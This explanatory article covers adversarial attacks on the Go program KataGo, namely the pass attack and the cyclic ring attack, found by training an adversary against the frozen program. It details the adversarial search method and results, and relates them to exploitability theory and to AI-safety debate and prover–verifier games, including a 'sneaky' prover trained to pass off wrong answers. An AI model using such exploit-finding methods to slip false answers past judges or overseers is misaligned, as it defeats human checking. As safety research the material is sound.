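# Exploits of superhuman self-play agents and what they show about distance from equilibrium

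## Go, self-play and two games for overseeing AI

Self-play, in which an AI system trains on games against copies of itself, has produced programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. AI safety researchers have proposed similar training for games in which AI systems argue for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to believe them. They hope that honesty is the best strategy in these games and that training will find the best strategy. Go is a good test of the second hope because researchers have tried hard to exploit the Go programs.

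AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, made the method famous. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, four games to one, and in 2017 it beat the champion Ke Jie. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts in computer games had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals do not count) form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two stones side by side there have six. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes all its stones off the board.

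A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. If a white group has only one eye, Black can fill every outside liberty and then play inside the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. If the group has two eyes, a black stone played in either one has no liberties, while the white group still has a liberty in the other, so Black can never fill both. A group is alive if it has two eyes or can be sure of getting them (there are a few other ways to live), and dead if the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does. Players may leave a dead group on the board for a long time before removing it. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the one with more liberties usually wins the race to capture, so strong players count liberties carefully.

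A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that Go programs mostly use, each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection surrounded only by their stones. White gets extra points for moving second, often 6.5 or 7.5, and the half point rules out a draw. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the usual computer rules, players skip this step and the board is scored more or less as it stands, so a player who passes before capturing dead enemy stones can lose the points around them.

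### Values, best responses and equilibria

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In game theory, a strategy specifies a move, or the odds of each move, for every situation that could come up. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent.

Matching pennies is about the smallest example. Anna and Ben each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, Anna wins a point from Ben, and if they differ, Ben wins a point from Anna. Say Anna shows heads 70 percent of the time. Ben's best response is to show tails every time: he wins 70 percent of the rounds, loses 30 percent, and gains 0.4 points a round on average. If Anna shows heads with probability p, a best-responding Ben gains |2p − 1| a round, which is zero only at p = 1/2. The most Anna can guarantee herself is therefore 0, and she gets it by tossing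 the coin fairly. This guaranteed amount is the minimax value of the game. With u(x, y) for Anna's average winnings when she plays x and Ben plays y, the value v satisfies

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides agree in every finite two-player zero-sum game, provided the players may randomise.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. If no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching, the strategies form an approximate equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who plays an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does.

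No strategy does better than Ben's "always tails" while Anna plays heads 70 percent of the time, but if she switches to always playing tails, she wins every round. So a player can exploit one opponent perfectly and still lose to nearly everyone else.

Nothing in Go is hidden or random, so optimal play needs no randomness, and because the half point rules out draws, one player must have a strategy that always wins. Nobody knows what it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170, with roughly 250 possible moves at each turn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) take it as certain for this reason that every Go program has weaknesses, though they could be very hard to find. An optimal strategy can play badly in positions that its own moves rule out, but it must play well in any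 position the opponent can steer towards, including through plans that no sensible player would try.

### How AlphaZero and KataGo learn

AlphaGo first learned from human games, using 30 million positions of expert play according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then generalized the method into AlphaZero, which starts from random play and is given only the rules.

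The central component is a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy p assigns a probability to every move, as a first guess at which moves are good. The value v estimates how the game will end, as a number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program does not simply play the move that the policy output favours. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move c with the highest

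V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions the search has examined after c, and P(c) is the policy output's probability for c. N(c) counts the earlier passes through c, N is the sum of those counts over all moves available at that point, and k is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy output rates highly and the search has tried less often. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the position to the tree and includes its value in the averages of all the moves that led there. On the opponent's turns, the search does the same from the opponent's side with the same network, so it always plans against a copy of the program itself.

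After several hundred passes the program counts how often the search tried each move and turns the counts into a set of probabilities π. This is normally a better guide than p, since it takes account of what happens some moves later. The program picks its move from π, goes on playing both sides until the game ends, and records the result z (+1, 0 or −1). Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

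(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where c is now just a small constant. The first term pulls the value output towards the actual result and the second pulls the policy output towards the choices of the search. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network makes for a better search, the better search supplies better targets, and the loop starts again.

Self-play works very well in Go. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues later matched the fully trained AlphaZero against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, and AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games.

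KataGo, the main target of the attacks, is an open-source program in the same line. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes its first full run, which played 4.2 million games of self-play over 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. The run used about a fiftieth of the computation behind ELF OpenGo, Facebook's earlier replication of AlphaZero, partly because KataGo's network gets more feedback from each game. AlphaZero's value output learns only from who won, which is one noisy bit per game. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who ends up owning each point on the board, so when it misjudges a corner, the training error identifies that corner.

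To keep self-play from repeating the same kinds of play, Wu follows AlphaZero in mixing random noise into the policy probabilities at the start of each search, with a quarter of the weight on the noise in KataGo. This helps the search find a single surprising move, but it seems much less likely to find a strange plan that takes dozens of moves to work.

The KataGo project has since moved to a public training run, to which volunteers contribute spare computing time. At the time of the attacks, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang and colleagues estimate that its strongest network had by then taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of training on a single graphics processor.

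A network's playing strength depends heavily on how long it searches, which is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that that strongest network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search and is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. They also tested it at ten million visits. The self-play games in Wu's run used far fewer, up to 1,000 visits on a quarter of the turns and up to 200 on the others.

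None of these figures measures the distance to perfect play, since a program can be much stronger than every human and still far from optimal. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) studied that distance directly, but on endgame puzzles with a special structure, for which a solver can work out the optimal moves. No such solver exists for the full game.

### Debate and prover–verifier games

People can often train an AI system by rating its answers, but this fails when the answers are too hard for them to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems debate instead. Both see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so debate is a zero-sum game. In the paper's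 example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare all the world's destinations. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, telling the truth should be the best way to win, and after training people can use the system's answer without running the debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a later theoretical paper, keeps the zero-sum form, with a formal verifier as the judge, and uses that form to justify training by self-play.

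In a prover–verifier game, one side argues and the other checks. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this game, in which a powerful but untrusted prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a weaker, trusted verifier. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. Their rewards align when the true answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no", so the game as a whole is not zero-sum. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of a plus, and the verifier learns to look there and say "no" if it finds none. In a good outcome, some prover can always convince the verifier of a true "yes" (completeness), and no prover can convince it of a false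 one (soundness).

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted the idea to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. Their prover is rewarded for convincing a verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it plays the "sneaky" role. The verifier is a smaller model that learns over successive rounds to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Unlike debate in its original form, this training needs problems with known answers. It is not self-play in the strict sense, because it pits different systems against each other, but the hope is still that players who train against each other will end up at an honest equilibrium, in which they give correct answers.

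### The question that Go raises

Go was important to the original case for debate. Irving and colleagues wrote that self-play could approximate optimal debate, and cited its results in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2. They also argued that AlphaZero can already be seen as a debater. If it is asked for the best move in some position, a novice cannot tell whether its answer is right. But a second copy can show a countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends. The rules of Go then determine the winner in place of a human judge, and even a novice can count the score.

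In its later pages, *AI safety via debate* acknowledges a gap in this argument. No practical system can reach optimal play, so everything depends on what approximately optimal play looks like. The paper also reports no known theory of why self-play should stably converge to optimal play.

Then Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games at superhuman settings, using only legal moves, although human amateurs beat these opponents. So the field's best example of self-play had produced an agent that was much stronger than any human but could still lose to a weak player with the right trick. Defences have since helped but have not removed the problem, according to the project's page, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

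These exploits hardly matter to people who use KataGo to study their own games. In a debate, though, the equivalent of the weak player with a trick would be a debater with a false answer and a way to get it past both the honest debater and the judge. How worrying that is depends on why self-play left such weaknesses in Go agents, and on whether training for debate or for a prover–verifier game would leave them for the same reasons.

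## The attacks that beat KataGo

Michael Dennis, one of Wang's co-authors, constructed a board position that KataGo handled badly, which gave the team the idea of attacking the program. Wang and colleagues print a position of this kind, in which Black has several columns of stones with gaps between them, next to a large white group. Whenever White plays into a gap, Black must immediately connect the columns on either side of it. At other times, Black can connect any two columns. If Black keeps doing this, the columns eventually surround the white group and Black captures it. People find this easy, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40 percent of the games.

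A position like this is weak evidence about how KataGo performs in real games, because perhaps no opponent could bring it about in one. So the team trained a program to start from an empty board and use legal moves to lead KataGo into positions it misplays.

### What the attacker may do

The team calls the program under attack the victim and the program they train to beat it the adversary. Like any other player, the adversary can only place a stone or pass on its turn. The victim's network stays frozen, so it cannot learn from its losses. The adversary can query this network, showing it any position and reading its outputs, but has no access to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access, and KataGo is free to download.

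A version of KataGo that trained for longer or searched more deeply would beat the old version simply by playing better Go, so a win over KataGo is not enough to show a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore track how much computation the adversary needs and look for non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. If the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, then the adversary cannot be winning through general skill.

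### Training against a frozen victim

The adversary learns much as KataGo did, with a network, a tree search and a training loop that pulls the network towards the results of the search. But it plays against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself, a method the team calls victim-play. The adversary trains only on positions where it is to move, since learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

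The search also has to change. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search plans against a copy of the program itself, which makes most traps look like bad moves. Suppose a trap wins the game if the victim overlooks it and loses if the victim finds the right answer. Ordinary search soon finds the answer itself and values the trap at close to −1. But if the victim's network gives the right answer a probability of only 5 percent, then against this particular victim the trap is worth

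0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.

*Adversarial MCTS*, the team's version of the search, makes this kind of estimate. On the adversary's turns, it picks moves with the same formula as KataGo's search, using move probabilities from the adversary's own network. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the victim's policy output. The average values and visit counts in the formula exclude unfinished positions where the victim is to move, presumably because the adversary's network was trained only on its own turns and would misjudge the others.

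This version, A-MCTS-S (for "sample"), predicts the victim perfectly if the victim plays without search, but underestimates its strength if it searches. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, fixes this by running a separate search for the victim each time the simulated game reaches the victim's turn, which takes much more compute. If the adversary examines 600 positions and gives the simulated victim 100 visits at each, it needs roughly 60,000 extra visits per move. The team trained both of their main adversaries with A-MCTS-S and reserved A-MCTS-R for experiments on how much a more accurate model of the victim would help.

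The adversary's network starts from random weights. The rules of the attack do not allow it to start from KataGo's weights, and Wang and colleagues also hoped that a random start would lead to odd strategies instead of another strong Go player. The network is also small, and by their measurements one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation that the strongest KataGo network needs.

A random player loses every game against KataGo, which gives it very little to learn from. KataGo's extra training targets help because the adversary can learn which points each side ended up owning, even from a lost game. The adversary also trained on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. It started against an early, weak checkpoint, one of the old versions of the network that the KataGo project publishes, and moved on to a stronger one once it won more than half of its games. After reaching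 the strongest network, the second of the two main adversaries faced it with 2 visits per move, then 4, 8, and so on up to 131,072. For most of these steps, it had to win 75 percent of its games before advancing.

### The pass attack

The first version of the paper, from November 2022, contained only one attack. The adversary secures a territory in one corner and lets KataGo take nearly everything else. It then scatters a few stones through KataGo's area, where they have little chance of surviving, and passes. KataGo also passes, which ends the game, and it loses.

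KataGo loses because of the scoring rules. Empty points count for a player only if that player's stones alone surround them, so a single black stone in a white area of a hundred empty points can make all hundred count for nobody. The rules in these matches automatically remove some dead stones, but only where the surrounding groups are certain to survive, and KataGo passed before making its groups that safe. The adversary's corner contained no KataGo stones, so it counted in full.

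Against the strongest KataGo network without search, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo's network. In a separate set of 250 games, Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's network always put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent after its last move, and on average predicted a win by about 134 points. It actually lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the outcome almost perfectly, so the positions were not too hard for a neural network to judge.

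The team wrote a few crude attacks by hand, including one that plays random moves along the edge of the board. Playing White, which gets bonus points for moving second, this edge attack won 45 percent of its games against KataGo's strongest network when the network played without search. A checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to the same attack. Four visits of search per move prevented most of these losses.

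Many Go players would say that KataGo really won the games it lost to the pass attack, because two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them, and count a huge win for KataGo. On this view, KataGo passed because it had learned, or been set, to play by human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play and used a rule set that it had trained on at least as often as any other. The network also receives the rules as part of its input. David Wu, KataGo's creator, independently confirmed the weakness. He estimated that these rules made up between a few percent and 20 percent of the training data, depending on how strictly one counts minor variants.

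The reply seems right, because a game's rules include its scoring and an optimal player would not lose a won game under the rules it was given. But the pass attack is still poor evidence about KataGo at full strength. With A-MCTS-S, the attack's win rate fell to 15 percent once KataGo had 8 visits per move. The more accurate A-MCTS-R won 88 percent of games at 8 visits but only 8 percent at 16, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

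Wang and colleagues then hand-coded a patch that forbids KataGo to pass until all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory that is permanently its own. A standard algorithm can check this by identifying groups that the opponent could never capture even if their owner passed on every turn. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch hardly affects KataGo's ordinary strength. The patched version won about 46 percent of its games against the unpatched one, both without search and with 2,048 visits.

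The patch created a new weakness, however. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first gets captured, so both players should leave it alone. Near the end of a game, the patched KataGo may have no other move and has to play into the seki. In a side experiment, the team trained an adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights, and it learned to set up sekis repeatedly. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

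### The cyclic attack

The team ran the random-start attack again on the patched KataGo. The new adversary found a different plan that also works on KataGo without the patch. The project's page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary forms a group that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. Those stones form a ring with enemy stones both inside and outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, and KataGo does nothing to rescue it until the adversary can capture all of it.

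A Go expert on the team analysed one such game move by move. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10, and a strong human would have been equally confident as Black. At move 20 the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape players normally consider dead. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and let Black take the centre. The expert suspects this makes the later stages of the attack easier, since KataGo tends to ignore moves in areas where it is already strong.

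From move 74, the adversary began using its "dead" stones to help encircle the black stones in the top left. It took more than a hundred moves to surround them, and by then they formed a loop. Black could have escaped at almost any time. Even at move 189, Black had a simple saving move that the expert thought someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo played elsewhere, and the loop could no longer be saved. The game continued for another 109 moves with Black hopelessly behind.

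KataGo's estimated win probability typically stays above 99 percent for most of a game like this and then collapses, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more gradually. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, the adversary doesn't have enough room to set up a ring, and it does not win.

Nobody on the team knew about this weakness beforehand, and the adversary used other strategies before finding it. Early in training, it beat weak checkpoints when they miscounted liberties in various tactical situations, and the expert could find no consistent strategy. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was letting KataGo build one enormous group, leaving many of its own stones around the group open to immediate capture, and then taking the group when it ran out of liberties. This beat the strongest network without search but almost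 never worked at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used rings. It began to beat KataGo consistently at higher visit counts only towards 500 million steps.

The adversary's results against the weakest checkpoint got worse during training. That checkpoint makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the big group. It does not seem to detect the danger any better than the strong networks do.

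### How much search helps

In the matches below, the fully trained adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

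More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are less precise than the others. With 50 games, the attacker's 72 percent win rate could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent, so the drop between one million and ten million visits could be due to chance. To finish those games in reasonable time, the team also split the search across parallel threads, 10 at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million, which tends to make KataGo weaker than it would be with the same number of visits in sequence.

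To see how search affected KataGo's play, the expert took ten games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. The team then had KataGo search those positions for longer, and at 500,000 visits it ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten. This is an improvement, and a patient user could run a search that long.

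But the adversary had adapted to opponents that search more. The expert compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 wins from the lower-search games, counting the moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself. The average was 8.4 moves at ten million visits and 6.4 in the other games. A search finds a capture only if it looks that far ahead, and each extra move multiplies the number of continuations to examine. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

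The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. Searching more did not improve its results and may have made them slightly worse, so its plan does not seem to depend on looking far ahead. A better model of KataGo would probably help more. In four of ten sampled games that it lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring, either immediately or one move later. In some of these cases, A-MCTS-S had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend, so the capture did not seem urgent. The team also examined five games at one million visits in which the adversary had given up a winning position. A-MCTS-R found the right move in all five, though it needed anywhere from 10 to 100,000 simulated visits. A stronger attacker would therefore probably win more often, and the table's win rates are best read as a minimum for how exploitable KataGo was.

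### Losing to a beginner

The adversary that wins 97 percent of its games against a superhuman program is bad at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at the game, played it twice and won by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors work, also lists Wang's two games against the pass adversary on its *Human games* page. He won both by more than 250 points on a 361-point board.

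The team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month, which gives stronger evidence than two games by one author. It played more than 2,300 games, and the server ranked it at about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks on KGS run from 30 for complete beginners down to 1, followed by the dan ranks of strong amateurs, so a 17 kyu player has learned little more than the basics.

These tests put the adversary at some disadvantage, because its search still modeled its human opponent as KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of human opponents would have helped much. The adversary already does badly against some older KataGo checkpoints, so its strategy seems to depend on how the networks it trained against play. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, told Scientific American of the adversaries the team trained later, "we've beaten them ourselves fairly easily."

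### Other programs and human players

The team also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, which were often wrong for these opponents. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). These rates are far below its 97 percent against KataGo, but a weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and a 17 kyu player should never beat a program that strong.

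People carried the attack over to other Go programs much better than the adversary did. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, one level below the top amateur rank. Pelrine studied the adversary's games, worked out the idea, and then played without computer help. The attacker sets up a group for the program to surround, encircles the resulting ring, and secures its capture before the program defends. The attacker also has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

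Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. FAR AI records that Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot on the server at the time. Pelrine also captured the ring in the other game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

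Pelrine then played JBXKata005 in handicap games, in which the weaker player puts several stones on the board before the stronger one moves. He gave the bot three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent practically every time. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded a group of the bot's stones by move 141, but the encirclement was full of holes, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither, lost the group and resigned.

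A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how large that handicap is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start against KataGo and won two games to one. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that many in the Go world would have called even one win a success. It describes the deciding game as a careful contest over territory, which Shin won by 11.5 points. Shin won the match narrowly with two extra stones, while an amateur who knew the trick could give KataGo nine and still win. The comparison is rough, because KataGo had only 20 seconds per move while Shin had five hours, and the version and hardware differed from those that Pelrine faced.

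Other players soon copied the method. Wang and colleagues list wins by humans using it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. David Wu and many others in the computer Go community confirmed the weakness in KataGo. The KataGo project began adding ring positions to its training data in December 2022.

At least one top professional apparently knows the idea too, though the source is weak. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post by a Chinese business-news account, Ke Jie told viewers of a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". The player makes chaotic moves, the program follows along, and its position gradually gets worse. Ke said this works even after giving the program nine stones, and traced it to research that set very weak AIs against strong ones. This sounds like the cyclic attack, but the post doesn't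 mention rings or describe a specific game, so it isn't evidence that the trick still works on the newest networks. Ke also claimed that knowing it in 2017 would have been enough to beat AlphaGo. Nobody outside DeepMind can check this, because the company never released the program.

### Why the cost was the surprise

Wang and colleagues were sure from the start that KataGo had weaknesses, but they could not know how hard these would be to find. There was a good argument that they would be very hard to find. If a simple plan beats the current network, self-play should eventually find it, and the network then learns to counter it, so tens of millions of games should have removed the easy exploits.

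KataGo's network learned from about 57 million games of self-play. The pass adversary needed 92,000 games and the cyclic adversary about a million, or less than 2 percent of KataGo's number. The cyclic adversary used a larger share of KataGo's training computation, 14 percent, mainly because the versions of KataGo it played later in training searched so many positions before every move. An earlier version of the adversary that had used 7.6 percent of KataGo's training computation won 94 percent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and a version that had used 4.7 percent won 65 percent of its games.

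Whether 14 percent is a small share is debatable, since it comes to more than 2,200 days, or about six years, on a single V100. The figure also leaves out the compute other people used to train the KataGo checkpoints they published. The adversary trained against successively stronger checkpoints, and an attacker with access only to the finished version of a closed program would have had a much harder start. On the other hand, the estimate of KataGo's training compute is a lower bound, so the true percentages are probably smaller. Pelrine's games also suggest that most of the adversary's compute went into finding the attack, since a person can use it without a computer.

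Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo to practise and analyse their games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

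## What exploitability measures and what it hides

KataGo lost 97.3 percent of its games to a program that beginners can beat. Whether this means KataGo is far from equilibrium depends on how we measure distance, and the standard measure, exploitability, gives odd results in Go.

### Exploitability and NashConv

In the notation used for matching pennies, u(x, y) is Anna's average winnings when she plays x and Ben plays y, and v is the value of the game. The exploitability of a strategy is how much a best response costs its player, compared with that value. For Anna's strategy x and Ben's strategy y:

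exploitability of x = v − (min over y′ of u(x, y′))

exploitability of y = (max over x′ of u(x′, y)) − v

An optimal strategy has an exploitability of zero, and every other strategy has a positive one. The sum of the two is the NashConv of the pair:

NashConv(x, y) = (max over x′ of u(x′, y)) − (min over y′ of u(x, y′)).

The value v cancels out of NashConv, so computing NashConv requires only a best response to each player. This is convenient because v is hard to find. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that finding it is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy.

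Papers define the exploitability of a pair of strategies differently. Timbers and colleagues use the average of the two players' figures, which is half of NashConv. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses the maximum across players but finds the sum easier for an algorithm to reduce. In a small three-player poker game, minimizing the sum brought the maximum down to 0.0016, while minimizing the maximum directly brought it down only to 0.0236.

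In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Some safety arguments about debate rely on such an ε. Anna's possible gain is her best result against y minus u(x, y), and Ben's is u(x, y) minus her worst result with x. These gains add up to NashConv, so in an ε-equilibrium NashConv is at most 2ε, and neither strategy has exploitability above 2ε.

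Rock-paper-scissors makes a good worked example. The winner of a round takes one point from the loser, the value is 0, and the optimal strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Suppose Anna instead plays rock 40 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 percent each. Ben's average winnings are then:

- always rock: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- always paper: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- always scissors: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

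Mixing these options can't do better than the best of them, so Anna's exploitability is 0.1. If Ben plays the same mix as Anna, both players break even and either could gain 0.1 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.2 and the pair is a 0.1-equilibrium.

An optimal opponent would never expose Anna's weakness, because playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each only breaks even against her. Timbers and colleagues note that this strategy also only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

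### What a trained adversary proves

Computing a best response exactly requires going through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for a form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points, and Go is vastly larger. But if one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, so researchers can train an adversary and see how well it does.

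Call the trained adversary's strategy a. It cannot hold the victim below the result that a true best response would, so

v − u(x, a) ≤ v − (min over y′ of u(x, y′)) = exploitability of x.

The adversary's winnings are therefore a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, however well or badly the adversary was trained. A failed attack proves very little, because the adversary may have learned badly. Timbers and colleagues think this happened when they trained an exploiter against a better-trained chess program, since the exploiter never won a game to learn from.

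Turning KataGo's losses into a bound also requires the value of the game. One colour in Go has a forced win, but nobody knows which. Tossing a coin for colours gets round this. Whatever the game is worth to Black, it is worth the opposite to White, so the game including the toss has a value of 0. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and taking the 97.3 percent as an average over both colours, KataGo's average result is

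0.027 × 1 + 0.973 × (−1) = −0.946.

Its exploitability is therefore at least 0.946, where 1 is the worst possible. With 1,000 games, sampling error means the bound could be between about 0.92 and 0.97.

This figure is for KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Searching more changes how the program plays, so in game theory each setting counts as a different strategy with its own exploitability. At ten million visits, where the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.44, with a wide margin of error. KataGo's true exploitability at that setting could be close to 1, because the adversary may have missed a better attack.

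### Why the number saturates

Timbers and colleagues raise an objection to using exploitability in games like chess and Go. They compare a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. The strong player is clearly better, but both are maximally exploitable.

To see why, suppose a Go program always plays the same move in the same position. If the toss gives it the colour that loses under perfect play, a perfect opponent beats it. If it gets the winning colour, either it beats everyone or some sequence of moves defeats it, and a best response can play that sequence every time. Its average result against a best response is therefore either 0 or −1, so its exploitability is either 0 or 1.

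No one believes that any current program plays Go perfectly, so anyone could have put such a program's exploitability at 1 before training an adversary. In this sense, 0.946 adds little to what was already known. But KataGo's play varies somewhat from game to game, and an attack that depended on one exact sequence would often fail when KataGo deviated from it. The high win rate therefore suggests that the cyclic attack works across many different games. Pelrine's wins by hand against several programs also suggest this.

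Exploitability is more useful in poker because payoffs vary in size. Timbers and colleagues give exact NashConv values for some deliberately bad strategies in a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets). Always folding has a NashConv of 1.5, always calling has 2.33, and acting at random has 8.8. Always folding is the closest poker equivalent of always resigning in Go, but it gives up only the forced bets, while resigning in Go counts the same as any other loss.

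### What else "distance from equilibrium" can mean

Exploitability, or how much a system loses to a best response, is the natural measure when an opponent is searching for weaknesses. But people who say a system is far from equilibrium may also mean that its moves differ from optimal ones, that it misplays many positions, or that someone could find an exploit with little effort. A system can be far from equilibrium by one of these four measures and close by another.

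How far a player's moves differ from optimal play is a poor guide to how much it can lose. In matching pennies played for a hundredth of a point, always showing heads has an exploitability of only 0.01, although an optimal player would show tails half the time. In Go, changing a perfect player's reply in a single position raises its exploitability from 0 to 1 if an opponent can force that position and the new reply loses. Two perfect players may also often choose different moves, since a winning position can offer several winning moves.

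The share of positions that a program misplays depends on where the positions come from. Suppose a program makes 100 moves per game and makes a losing mistake in one in a million positions from ordinary games. Ordinary opponents would see such a mistake about once in 10,000 games, but an opponent who knew how to reach one of these positions could see it in every game. Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles give an error rate for one set of positions, but an adversary has no reason to stick to positions like those.

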